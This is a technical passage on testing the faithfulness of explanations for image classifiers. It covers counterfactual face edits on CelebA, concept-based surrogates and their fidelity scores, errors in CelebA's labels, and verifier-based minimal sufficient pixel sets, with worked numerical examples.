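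These measures also reward incomplete explanations. Rodríguez and colleagues call it trivial to explain a smile classifier by adding a smile, so DiVE can hold fixed the latent variables to which the classifier is most sensitive. This is a sensible way to look for errors, but the resulting explanations leave out what the classifier relies on most.

### A smile classifier that depends on gender

A planted bias gives the tester some idea of what the edits should show. Rodríguez and colleagues trained one smile classifier on CelebA pictures in which the men smiled and the women did not, and another on pictures without this bias. They applied three explainers to both and used an oracle to measure how often an edit changed the person's apparent gender. Progressive Exaggeration (PE), an earlier method, trains its generator on the same data as the classifier.

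| Classifier and target of the edit | PE | xGEM+ | DiVE | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, towards "smiling" | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Biased, towards "not smiling" | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Unbiased, towards "smiling" | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Unbiased, towards "not smiling" | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Rodríguez and colleagues call the last column, the difference between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women, the ground truth. They judge an explainer by how close its value is to this difference. For the biased classifier, all three explainers' values are far too low. DiVE is closest for edits towards "not smiling" and xGEM+ for edits towards "smiling", though xGEM+ often changed the person's identity.

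The accuracy gap is useful evidence that the classifier learned the bias, but it doesn't measure the share of edits that should change gender. Both should be 1 for a classifier that uses only gender and 0 for one that ignores it. They can differ for classifiers in between. For example, a classifier that gives gender a small weight may still classify every face correctly, and so have no gap, even though gender contributes to every score.

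The unbiased classifier is more helpful, because it shows how often gender changes when gender is of little use to the classifier. DiVE's generator was not trained on the biased data, so it should add about the same number of unwanted changes for both classifiers. Subtracting the unbiased classifier's figures from the biased classifier's leaves 0.12 for edits towards "smiling" and 0.29 for edits towards "not smiling". DiVE therefore detects the bias, though less strongly than the raw figures suggest. The same subtraction is less reliable for PE, because its generator was trained on the same biased pictures as its classifier and may also have learned to link gender with smiling.

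The oracle classified 89 per cent of DiVE's faces as male after edits that made the biased classifier predict "smiling". Only 22 per cent of those edits changed the gender, so at least 67 per cent of the faces must have looked male beforehand. The share of men after editing is therefore poor evidence of what the edits changed.

### Adding an eyebrow classifier to a smile classifier

In the experiment on gender, the biased classifier had to learn its bias from the data. Cohen and colleagues instead built one whose bias is certain, by adding the outputs of two existing classifiers:

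f_biased = f_smiling + 0.3 f_arched eyebrows

The counterfactual alignment test creates an edit for one classifier and measures how a second classifier responds to it. The relative change is the change in the second classifier's output divided by the change in the first's. A value of 1 means both outputs fell by the same amount, and 0 means the second output did not change.

For the original smile classifier, the relative change of the eyebrow classifier was 0.01, and the eyebrows looked the same in the edited picture. For the combined classifier, it was 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed. The first result serves as a control because it shows that the generator does not automatically change this person's eyebrows along with the smile. However, both results come from a single photograph.

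The relative change can show that the classifier depends on an attribute, but not how strongly. The relative change for eyebrows was 0.97, so if the combined output fell by 0.60, the eyebrow output fell by 0.97 × 0.60 = 0.58. With a weight of 0.3, the eyebrow output accounts for about 0.17 of the combined fall, or 29 per cent, and the smile output accounts for the other 0.43.

The test was also easier than a realistic one, because the classifier that detected the bias was the one Cohen and colleagues had added. An independently trained eyebrow classifier might react to different details. Their face classifiers also differ only in the last layer, so they share nearly all their internal features, including any spurious ones. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this risk with classifiers of cows and chickens that both respond to a beach. Editing the beach changes both outputs, so they appear to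 share something about the animals. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several classifiers trained on different datasets for each concept.

They also applied alignment to classifiers of blond hair. With ordinary training, the relative change of a classifier for "male" was −0.052. With training designed to reduce error in the worst-performing group, it was 0.025, and the hair classifier performed better on faces that break the usual link between hair and gender. The result is in the expected direction, but both values are close to zero, so a tester who saw only the −0.052 would have little reason to suspect a problem.

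### Judging an explanation by whether it helps repair the classifier

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) compares explainers by how useful their edits are. If edited faces reveal a classifier's shortcut, they should also help remove it.

They trained blond-hair classifiers on CelebA pictures in which gender matched the hair label 98 per cent of the time, a much stronger correlation than CelebA naturally has. The test set has 1,000 pictures divided equally between blond and non-blond men and women, so a classifier can't do well on it by relying on gender. The repair has four steps.

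1. An explainer edits a face to make the classifier change its answer.
2. A teacher judges whether the edit changed the hair colour. In the main experiments, the teacher is a classifier trained without the artificial bias.
3. If the hair colour changed, the edit is a legitimate reason for a new answer, and the procedure discards it. If it did not change, the procedure adds the edited face to the training data with its original label.
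4. The classifier trains further on the enlarged data.

For example, an edit might turn a blond woman into a blond man and change the classifier's answer to "not blond". The teacher labels the edited picture "blond" because the hair is still blond, so the classifier learns from it that men can be blond. Each explainer supplied 800 edited faces for training and 200 for validation.

#### Calculating Gain

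Gain is the share of the remaining error that the repair removes. Bender and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for each of the four groups and take the plain average, A:

Gain = 100 × (A after − A before) / (1 − A before)

Suppose a classifier is right on 96 per cent of blond women, 94 per cent of non-blond men, 30 per cent of non-blond women and 20 per cent of blond men. The average is 60 per cent, which leaves an error of 40 points. If the repair raises the average to 74 per cent, it removes 14 of those 40 points, so the Gain is 35. A Gain of 100 would mean perfect accuracy in all four groups, and a negative Gain means that the repair made the classifier worse.

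#### DiDAE's edits

The paper's own explainer, DiDAE, converts a face into 768 numbers using CLIP, a large pretrained image network. It uses CelebA's labels to find two perpendicular directions in the space of these numbers, one for blond hair and one for "male". It then moves the face along one of them to the most extreme value found in a set of real pictures. A linear approximation of the classifier determines only whether the face moves forward or backward along that direction. A diffusion model then generates the new face, using a stored noise code that preserves details such as pose and layout.

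The classifier under test therefore has little influence on what the edit looks like, which makes DiDAE close to a controlled experiment. One edit changes hair colour, another changes gender, and the tester observes the classifier's response to each. An edit that doesn't change the classifier's answer also shows that this change alone was not enough.

The separation is still incomplete, because moving along the "male" direction may change several features at once. DiDAE can show that the classifier responds to the combined change, but not which features cause the response.

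#### SCE and DiDAE compared

The strongest competitor is SCE, which repeatedly adjusts a face using the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model. FastDiME is a faster variant of DiME, and DAE moves every face in the same direction. The table gives results for CelebA, where a non-adversarial flip is a change to the face that changes the predictions of both the classifier and a second network trained separately to imitate it. Requiring both predictions to change is meant to filter out noise that fools only one network.

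| Explainer | Training runs | Non-adversarial flips | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 4 | 53.6% ± 2.3 | 5.0 ± 13.8 |
| DiME | 1 | 19.5% | 16.0 |
| FastDiME | 4 | 8.4% ± 2.2 | 13.1 ± 3.2 |
| SCE | 1 | 96.5% | 23.4 |
| DiDAE | 4 | 58.9% ± 1.3 | 35.5 ± 2.3 |

SCE changes the classifier's answer far more often than DiDAE, but DiDAE's edits remove more of the error. This may be partly because a classifier that relies on both hair and gender is harder to flip with an edit that changes only one. Suppose the classifier adds +1 for blond hair or −1 for other hair, and +1 for a woman or −1 for a man, then predicts "blond" if the sum is positive. A blond woman scores 2. Darkening her hair lowers the score to 0, where the answer could go either way, while changing both hair and gender lowers it to −2. The second edit flips the answer reliably, but a viewer can't tell from it which change mattered.

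Bender and colleagues rank Gain above the other scores because the others depend on the outputs of neural networks. A noise pattern that fooled every network trained on similar data would count as a non-adversarial flip, and it could also mislead the oracle. Gain ultimately depends on accuracy on real photographs with known labels. Bender and colleagues add that SCE often paints masks and textures onto faces, and they print edits of 16 randomly chosen faces so readers can check.

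Their claim that Gain is immune to meaningless edits, because the classifier learns nothing from such edits, is too strong. Adversarial training relies on such edits, and it can change what a network responds to, as Shah and colleagues' robust networks suggest. SCE's Gain of 23.4 also shows that an explainer can be useful even if its edits often look unnatural.

#### Weighing the result

A high Gain shows that the edited faces are useful training data, but not that they describe the classifier. Pictures of blond men labelled "blond" would probably help any classifier that had seen few blond men, whatever rule it had learned. The procedure does connect the edits to the classifier by keeping only those that change its prediction. To measure how much this selection matters, a tester could repeat the repair with the same number of gender edits chosen at random, including those that leave the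 prediction unchanged. If the Gain stayed the same, a high Gain would be weak evidence of faithfulness.

Gain also depends on the teacher. DiDAE's Gain was 32.7 when the oracle judged every picture, but 20.9 in the same training run when people judged each type of edit once from a collection of examples. The lower figure is below the 23.4 that SCE reached with the oracle. The oracle has probably also learned some of CelebA's natural correlations, so it may accept or reject some edits for the wrong reason. Gain also depends on the type of classifier. With a linear classifier on top of CLIP's numbers, which DiDAE edits, the Gain was 70.6.

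The comparison also favours DiDAE because its two directions come from CelebA's labels for blond hair and gender, which are the correct feature and the planted bias. SCE has to find the relevant changes by following the classifier's gradient. A practitioner who did not suspect a gender bias would not know to give DiDAE the gender direction. Bender and colleagues acknowledge a related advantage in three of their other scores, because the oracle used for those scores learned from the same labels as DiDAE's directions.

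Bender and colleagues also tested a version of DiDAE that searches a general dictionary of 6,144 directions for the ones a classifier uses. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, they selected training pictures so that a water jet indicated the correct answer. The search ranked the water jet first, with 92 edits that changed both the classifier's answer and the intended direction. A linear imitation of the classifier predicted 309 changes for another direction, but only four occurred when they ran the real classifier on the edited pictures. This shows the value of checking edits on the classifier itself. The test is weaker evidence that the method can find an unknown shortcut, because they had used the dictionary's own water-jet direction to select the training pictures, so the dictionary was certain to contain the answer.

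SCE's result on CelebA comes from a single training run because each run takes days. A lead of 12 points is large compared with DiDAE's variation of 2.3, but DAE's results varied by 13.8, so one run may be misleading. On artificial pictures of a grey square, where both methods had four runs, SCE had the higher Gain, 90.6 to 77.0. The correct and spurious features occupy separate areas in those pictures, which suits SCE.

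One of the paper's lower-ranked scores, called unbiasedness, is closer to a test of faithfulness than Gain is. It measures which feature the classifier follows on pictures where hair and gender conflict, and how often, then compares that rate with the share of edits that change the same feature more than the other. If the classifier follows gender in 80 per cent of conflicts, but gender is the larger change in 60 per cent of the edits, the score is 60/80, or 75 per cent. On CelebA, SCE scored 77.9 and DiDAE 72.3 ± 9.3, so this score shows no clear difference between the two. The score still relies on the oracle to measure the edits, and the oracle learned from the labels that define DiDAE's directions.

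## Testing explanations stated in facial attributes

A concept explanation names facial attributes and gives each a weight, whereas someone looking at an edited face has to work out which attributes changed. To test a concept explanation, researchers usually build a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts alone, and count how often the surrogate and the classifier agree.

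### Building the explanation and its surrogate

Most methods start from h, the list of numbers the classifier computes for each picture just before its last layer, and then take three steps.

1. Find a direction v for each concept. If labels are available, a linear model learns to separate, say, faces with lipstick from faces without it, and its weights become v. Without labels, an algorithm looks for recurring patterns in h, and a person names each one after looking at the pictures that show it most strongly.
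2. Score each picture on each concept by multiplying h and v number by number and adding up the products. Call the score c.
3. Give each concept an importance a, and predict the classifier's output as a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … plus a constant.

A cruder version ignores the internal values and uses CelebA's yes/no labels as the scores.

Fidelity is the share of n test pictures on which the surrogate and the classifier choose the same class:

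Fidelity = (number of pictures with the same predicted class) / n

High fidelity supports only the claim that the surrogate matches the classifier's predicted class on pictures like those tested. Matching all the outputs is harder. If the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and the surrogate gives 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the predicted class is the same but the other two are in the wrong order. The strongest claim is that all the outputs match on every possible picture, including altered ones. If that were true, the surrogate would predict the effect of any change to a picture, but no finite test set can establish that the outputs always match.

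### Lipstick and gender

Suppose a classifier uses only gender, putting women's faces in class 1 and men's in class 0. A surrogate uses only lipstick. Lipstick and gender agree in 95 per cent of 1,000 test faces.

| Faces | Number | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with lipstick | 450 | 1 | 1 |
| Women without lipstick | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Men with lipstick | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Men without lipstick | 500 | 0 | 0 |

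The surrogate's fidelity is 95 per cent, although lipstick has no effect on the classifier. A surrogate that used the right attribute, gender, but detected it wrongly in 8 per cent of faces would have a lower fidelity of 92 per cent.

As in the conflict check for planted rules, the 50 faces in the middle rows distinguish the two explanations, because the lipstick surrogate is wrong on all of them. A tester should therefore report fidelity separately for each of the four groups. Changing only the lip colour would also distinguish the explanations, since it always changes the surrogate's output but never the classifier's.

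### Fitting a surrogate near one decision

A surrogate can cover a single face instead of all faces. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) explains each face by describing the nearest point at which the classifier changes its decision. On CelebA, the classifier separated smiling women (labelled "smiling" and not "male") from everyone else with 91.5 per cent test accuracy. The method has four steps.

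1. An autoencoder, trained separately from the classifier, compresses the face into a code of 100 numbers.
2. The method draws straight lines from this code to those of nearby faces in the other class. It finds where the classifier's decision changes on each line and keeps the closest such point.
3. It generates 500 codes around that point, decodes each into a face and records the classifier's decision.
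4. Linear models trained on 9,000 labelled faces convert each code into probabilities for nine attributes. A linear surrogate then predicts the classifier's decisions from these probabilities.

Over 30 test faces, the surrogate matched an average of 97.3 per cent of the classifier's decisions on the generated faces. A version of LIME adapted to the same attributes had an R² of 32.7 per cent. R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's probabilities that a surrogate accounts for, so the two figures measure different things. They also come from different generated faces, since LIME gives most weight to faces close to the original rather than those near the boundary. Vlassopoulos and colleagues warn that it makes no sense to score one method on the other's sample.

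Fidelity and R² can differ widely. For example, 20 points lie on a line, with nine at −1, nine at +1, one at −10 and one at +10. A classifier gives probability 0 to the negative points and 1 to the positive ones. The straight line that best fits these probabilities puts all 20 points in the same class as the classifier does, so its fidelity is 100 per cent, but its R² is only 33 per cent.

One measure in the study that does apply to both methods is how far a face's code has to move in the direction given by the explanation before the decision changes. The results were nearly the same, 2.0 and 2.1. But on artificial flowers with a known labelling rule, the new method's weights were much closer to the rule than LIME's.

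On CelebA, both methods gave weight to gender and smiling, as expected, but also to an open mouth and blurriness. Vlassopoulos and colleagues conclude that the classifier is improperly sensitive to the last two. A concept explanation can report blurriness but a heatmap cannot, because blurriness has no location in the picture. However, the attribute directions come from the autoencoder and the labels, so they can mix correlated attributes, as edited faces can. Vlassopoulos and colleagues warn that if all the men in a dataset had short hair, the attribute "male" would also stand for hair length. Their direction for "open mouth" may likewise include part of a smile.

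The 97.3 per cent figure also leaves out some difficult cases. The 30 test faces came only from the 91 per cent of faces for which compressing and decoding the picture did not change the classifier's decision.

### What earlier fidelity scores left out

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, examined methods that discover concepts without labels. They found that each new method came with its own measure of faithfulness and that nobody had compared these measures. They criticise the existing surrogates on three points.

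The measures published with the methods ICE and ConceptSHAP have three problems. First, their surrogates, which reproduce the classifier's output from the concept scores, are complex. ICE's surrogate uses the scores to rebuild all the classifier's internal values, then runs the classifier's own last layer on them. ConceptSHAP's does the rebuilding with an extra neural network of about a million weights. A reader who sees only a list of concepts and importances can't do these calculations, so a surrogate's success doesn't show that the list accounts for the output. Second, neither measure uses the importances, so wrong importances don't affect the score. Third, both measures score only one class per picture and ignore errors on the other classes.

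Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the results, as in step 3 above, with no weights to train. SURF has two error measures, both covering all the classes. The first is the average error in the raw scores. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

To compare the measures, they needed explanations whose order of faithfulness was known. They took the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects, and rewrote its weights as one direction and one importance per class, which reproduces the layer exactly. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions too. The first three columns give the share of pictures on which the surrogate matched the network's predicted class.

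| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF | SURF, probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random directions as well | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure cannot detect random importances, and ConceptSHAP's gives its best score to pure noise. ConceptSHAP's extra network matched 97.6 per cent of the predictions from random directions, so the 9 per cent it matched from the correct directions is probably a failure of training. If so, the score depends more on that training than on the explanation. A surrogate can also choose the right class while getting the probabilities wrong. In the middle row, where the importances are random, the SURF surrogate chose the right class 97.5 per cent of the time, but its probabilities were almost as wrong as those of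 the fully random explanation.

SURF does well in this comparison partly because its surrogate has the same form as the layer it imitates. The "perfect" explanation is also useless to a reader, since it means only that a picture belongs to a class if it scores high in that class's direction. SURF covers only the last layer, and it tests the surrogate's numerical outputs without checking the names people give to directions. If a person labels a direction "lipstick" when it responds to gender, the outputs and the score don't change.

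### Results on CelebA

Kumar and Ahuja also trained MobileNetV2, a small standard network, to predict CelebA's attributes. Its average accuracy against the labels was 91.55 per cent. The table below shows how well surrogates built from the concepts each method discovered, five per attribute, reproduced the network's outputs.

| Method | Predictions reproduced | Average error in raw score |
|---|---|---|
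| MCD | 96.6% | 2.83 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 81.9% | 3.16 |
| ICE | 76.1% | 5.55 |
| ConceptSHAP | 51.0% | 7.75 |
| CDISCO | 50.7% | 6.77 |
| CRAFT | 19.6% | 6.87 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even MCD's average error is large enough to change a probability from 0.50 to 0.94. They suggest that most methods perform poorly because they look for each class's concepts only in pictures of that class, so the concepts don't fit other pictures well.

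They count the top three methods as clearly better than chance, but this is doubtful for ICE because most CelebA labels are "no". *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) lists the labels of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces, and only about 24 per cent are "yes". If the network's predictions have a similar balance, a surrogate that always answered "no" would match about 76 per cent of them, the same as ICE. One that always answered "yes" would match about 24 per cent, close to CRAFT's result. In that case, the sparse autoencoder does only slightly better than always answering "no", and only MCD does much better.

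MCD did well partly because its explanation was longer and copied more of the network. Each of its concepts is a group of directions, so five concepts can contain far more than five numbers. Kumar and Ahuja also calculated the concepts' importances directly from the weights of the network's last layer.

### Errors in CelebA's labels

The concepts in that experiment had no names. To state an explanation in terms of lipstick or smiling, a tester needs labels, and CelebA's are often wrong or inconsistent. The dataset's creators say only that a professional labelling company supplied them. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out that the documentation has little information about who the annotators were or how they settled unclear cases. CelebA's "male" label records how a person looked to an annotator, not how that person identifies.

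Wu and colleagues checked CelebA's labels in three ways. They had two people independently label 1,000 faces, to see how consistent such judgements can be. They then counted how often CelebA gives two copies of the same face different labels. Finally, they used at least 500 faces with each label to estimate how many of CelebA's labels are wrong for the 12 attributes on which the two people agreed at least 95 per cent of the time.

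| Attribute | Two people disagreed (of 1,000) | Copies labelled differently (of 5,068) | "Yes" labels wrong | "No" labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No beard | 34 | 119 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 16 | 79 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Wearing lipstick | 133 | 159 | not estimated | not estimated |
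| Smiling | 141 | 196 | not estimated | not estimated |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | not estimated | not estimated |

The two people agreed about high cheekbones no more often than if they had tossed coins. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classes 16 of the 40 attributes as objective, including lipstick and smiling, but the two people disagreed about each of those two on more than 13 per cent of the faces.

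Other audits also found many errors. For *MAAD-Face* (2020), three people checked 100 pictures per attribute and found 85 per cent of CelebA's labels correct overall, with 91 per cent for lipstick and 100 per cent for "male". In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022), Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues examined 100 random pictures for a handful of attributes and judged 15 mislabelled. From this they estimate that about 30,000 pictures in the whole dataset are mislabelled, though with a sample of 100 the true share could plausibly be from 9 to 23 per cent. They work for Cleanlab, which makes software for finding such errors.

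The audits also disagree with each other. *MAAD-Face* found only 6 per cent of the "yes" labels for goatees wrong, whereas Wu and colleagues found 57.4 per cent wrong. For open mouths, the figures in *MAAD-Face* imply more errors among the "yes" labels than among the "no" labels, the reverse of Wu and colleagues' result. *MAAD-Face* used small samples and calls its figures indicative only, but the goatee gap is large enough to suggest that the auditors used different definitions. Wu and colleagues note that short facial hair is ambiguous. They also judged cropped faces, so a "yes" label for a necklace visible only in the full photograph counted as an error.

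### How wrong labels distort a concept

Wu and colleagues' results for open mouths show that the label errors are not random. If they were, a direction learned from many faces might still be roughly right. Wu and colleagues corrected the labels for the whole dataset, partly by hand and partly with trained classifiers. This raised the number of "yes" labels by 29,990, so at least 15 per cent of the pictures got a new label. Four networks that they then trained on the original labels matched about 94 per cent of the original test labels but only 85 to 86 per cent of the corrected ones.

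If the errors in 15 per cent of the test labels were random, no network could match much more than 85 per cent of the labels. The networks matched 94 per cent, so they must have learned to predict many of the errors from the pictures. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) found that errors in the "mouth slightly open" label are correlated with smiling, blurriness and high cheekbones. A direction learned from the original labels may therefore represent a mixture of these attributes. *DiffInf* (2026) describes how labels that contradict the picture cause this during training, by repeatedly shifting the model's decision boundary.

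The same errors can raise the fidelity of an explanation. Suppose a tester explains one of these networks with the single concept "mouth slightly open" and uses CelebA's labels as the concept scores. Fidelity is 94 per cent, because the network learned the errors from the same source. With the corrected labels, it falls to about 85 per cent. The lower figure is the better guide for a reader who takes "mouth slightly open" literally. Even the corrected labels depend on how "open" is defined, and Wu and colleagues count a mouth as open if it holds a straw or a cigarette.

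### How wrong labels distort the lipstick test

Label errors matter most in the small groups that distinguish one explanation from another. Suppose that 9 per cent of the lipstick labels for the 1,000 faces in the lipstick example are wrong at random, in line with *MAAD-Face*, and that all the gender labels are right. Lipstick and gender would then appear to conflict on about 86 of the 950 faces where they actually agree, and on about 45 of the 50 where they actually conflict. Only about a third of the apparent conflicts would be real.

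If the classifier really uses lipstick and ignores gender, its answers on the 86 false conflicts will match the gender labels, because in those pictures the person's real lipstick use matches their gender. The tester would see the classifier follow gender in about two thirds of the apparent conflicts and wrongly conclude that it uses gender. Checking the conflicting faces by hand would prevent this mistake and is feasible for 131 pictures.

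The 95 per cent agreement in this example is also higher than in CelebA itself. Among the duplicate faces, 5,648 are labelled as women but only 4,882 as wearing lipstick, so the two labels disagree on at least 7.6 per cent. The dataset should therefore contain plenty of faces with conflicting labels to check.

### When a surrogate is good enough

A defender of surrogates can reply that every short explanation leaves something out, and that this matters only if it affects what people do with the explanation. Vlassopoulos and colleagues make a similar argument for ignoring probabilities. A person refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have lowered the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would want to know what would have changed the decision. A surrogate that matches the model's decisions near the boundary is more useful for that purpose than one that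 matches its probabilities everywhere.

The reply is reasonable if the use is specific enough to test. Suppose someone wants to estimate how many faces in a large collection the gender-based classifier will put in class 1. The lipstick surrogate predicts 455 in every 1,000, and the classifier puts 495 there. If an error of four percentage points is acceptable, the surrogate is accurate enough, whatever the classifier relies on. But this works only if the new faces resemble the test faces. Fidelity falls from 95 to 65 per cent in a collection of staff photographs where half the people are women, 30 per cent of the women wear lipstick and none of the men do.

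Ordinary fidelity is the wrong measure for the mortgage applicant's question, even when the population stays the same. The lipstick surrogate suggests that a woman or a man without lipstick could get into class 1 by putting some on, but the classifier already puts the woman there, and lipstick would make no difference for the man. Because the surrogate leaves out gender, it would also mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier treats men and women differently.

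## What can be proved about an explanation of a small network

An explanation that holds for every picture tested may still fail on an untested one. For a small network, software can rule this out for one kind of claim, that certain pixels are enough to determine the predicted class. The proof uses only the network's weights, so nobody has to know in advance what rule the network follows.

### Sufficient sets of pixels

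A set of pixels is sufficient for a prediction if no allowed change to the other pixels changes the predicted class while those in the set keep their values. The tester decides whether the other pixels may take any value from black to white or may each change by at most a set amount ε. As in the definition by Madsen and colleagues, the claim is relative to a stated family of interventions, but it concerns only the class and must hold for every allowed change.

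The full set of pixels is always sufficient, so a useful explanation has to be smaller. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one pixel makes it insufficient.

Suppose a network takes three pixels, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and returns "positive" if 2a + b + c exceeds 1.5. The picture to explain is (1, 1, 1).

| Pixels kept at 1 | Lowest possible score | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
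| b | 1 | No |
| c | 1 | No |
| a | 2 | Yes |
| b and c | 2 | Yes |

Both {a} and {b, c} are minimal, and they have no pixel in common. Each is a correct explanation of the same prediction, so two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. The set {b, c} also omits the pixel with the largest weight, so a sufficient set may not include everything the network uses.

### How a verifier finds a minimal set

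A verifier is a program that searches for an allowed picture that the network puts in a different class. It either returns such a picture or proves that none exists. In a network of ReLU units, the calculation is linear once we know which units output 0, and standard algorithms can then search it completely. A network with 20 such units has at most 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of zero and nonzero outputs. Verifiers save time by excluding many patterns at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

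Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a verifier to shrink the explanation one pixel at a time.

1. Begin with every pixel fixed at its value in the picture.
2. Free the next pixel, so that it can vary within the allowed range along with all the pixels freed earlier.
3. Ask the verifier for a picture within this range that has a different class.
4. If there is none, leave the pixel free. Otherwise fix it again and keep it in the explanation.
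5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every pixel has had its turn.

One pass over the pixels is enough, because a pixel that had to stay fixed when fewer others were free must also stay fixed when more are free. For each pixel in the final set, the verifier has also found a counterfactual, a picture in which changing that pixel and some free ones changes the class.

The result depends on the order in which the pixels are checked. In the three-pixel example, starting with a leaves {b, c}, and starting with b or c leaves {a}. Pixels already freed also have to stay free during later checks. Any one of the three pixels can vary alone without changing the class, so checking them separately would wrongly suggest that none is needed.

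The final set is sufficient as long as the verifier never approves a range that contains a violation. It is minimal only if the verifier also always reaches an answer. A faster, incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", and the procedure then keeps the pixel to be safe.

### Results on handwritten digits

Wu, Wu and Barrett tested VeriX on a very small MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten units each and 92.26 per cent accuracy. They allowed each free pixel to change by up to 5 per cent. The table gives averages per digit and includes two heuristic methods, LIME and Anchors. Anchors looks for segments of a picture that are almost sufficient for the prediction, but doesn't prove that they are.

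| Method | Pixels in the explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive pixels first | 180.6 | 175 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157 s |
| VeriX, incomplete verifier | 330.8 | 106 s |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9 s |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13 s |

To find the least sensitive pixels, the researchers inverted each pixel in turn and measured the change in the network's confidence. Setting pixels to 0 would have left the black background unchanged, and the explanations also contain background pixels. For example, some pixels at the left and in the middle of a handwritten 2 have to stay dark to rule out a 0 or a 3.

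The comparison with Anchors is less decisive than it looks. Wu, Wu and Barrett pasted other MNIST pictures behind each of 100 Anchors explanations, 1,000 times each, and the predicted class stayed the same throughout for only 37 of them. They list VeriX as 100 per cent robust, but its guarantee covers pixel changes of at most 5 per cent, while pasting in another digit can turn black pixels white. VeriX explanations might fail that test too. The sizes of the two methods' explanations aren't directly comparable either, because an explanation that has to withstand larger changes needs more pixels.

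In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) attempted the harder task of letting free pixels take any value. Their MNIST network had hidden layers of 30 and 10 units and was 96.6 per cent accurate. They chose the 100 digits it was least confident about, which tend to need larger explanations, and allowed one hour for each.

They also calculated how small an explanation could be. A pixel that can change the class by itself must be in every sufficient set, and so must at least one of any two pixels that can change it together. In the three-pixel example, changing a and b together, or a and c together, changes the class. Every sufficient set therefore needs at least one pixel, and {a} reaches that limit. On MNIST, the explanations found within the hour were on average at most 1.61 times the smallest possible size.

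Bassan and Katz's new procedure settled the status of 40.4 per cent more pixels in the hour than their own version of an earlier verification method, and its explanations were 9.7 per cent smaller. When they grouped neighbouring pixels into segments and freed whole segments at a time, every run finished, but the explanations contained more pixels.

They report that heuristic methods were much faster but very often gave incorrect explanations, meaning that the selected pixels were not sufficient. LIME does not guarantee sufficiency, so this result shows that its maps should not be read as lists of sufficient pixels, but not that they are wrong about the effects LIME is meant to measure.

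### Larger networks

Complete verification soon becomes slow. With a 3 per cent limit on changes, VeriX took about 83 minutes per digit on a small convolutional network. With an incomplete verifier, it took about 31 minutes per digit on an MNIST network with 50,960 ReLU units, and about two and a half hours on a traffic-sign network with 106,416 units. The explanations found with the incomplete verifier were sufficient but larger than necessary.

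*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that produces smaller explanations in less time. It makes fewer queries by testing pixels in batches. Later research has kept the same basic definition. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), for example, also defines minimal sufficient sets within a limited range of changes and computes them with standard verifiers.

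*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriX+ as the best earlier method but criticizes it for still needing a good order in which to test the pixels. Choosing that order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. FAME avoids this problem by calculating an upper limit on how much each pixel could weaken the prediction.

In the three-pixel example, the score of (1, 1, 1) is 4, which is 2.5 above the threshold. Freeing a can lower the score by at most 2, and freeing b or c by at most 1 each. A group of pixels is safe to free if freeing them can lower the score by less than 2.5 in total. The largest such group is {b, c}, with a total of 2, so the explanation is {a}.

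In a real network the limits are conservative estimates, so FAME may keep pixels it could have freed. It then searches for adversarial changes to find which of the remaining pixels are needed, and can run VeriX+ on the rest. Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The explanations are provably sufficient, but FAME's faster first stage does not guarantee that they are minimal.

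*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states that verifiers do not yet scale to the most advanced networks. It also proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is extremely hard even for networks that only add up the outputs of parts that each take a few features as input. A standard CelebA face, at 178 by 218 pixels, has 38,804 pixels to check, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit, and each check would involve a much larger network.

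### How the allowed range changes the answer

A proof of sufficiency holds only for the range of changes it covers. For example, the three pixels might take any value between 0 and 1, while the proof covers only changes of up to ε.

| Limit on each change, ε | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| Below 0.625 | The empty set |
| From 0.625 to below 0.833 | {a}, {b} and {c} |
| From 0.833 to 1 | {a} and {b, c} |

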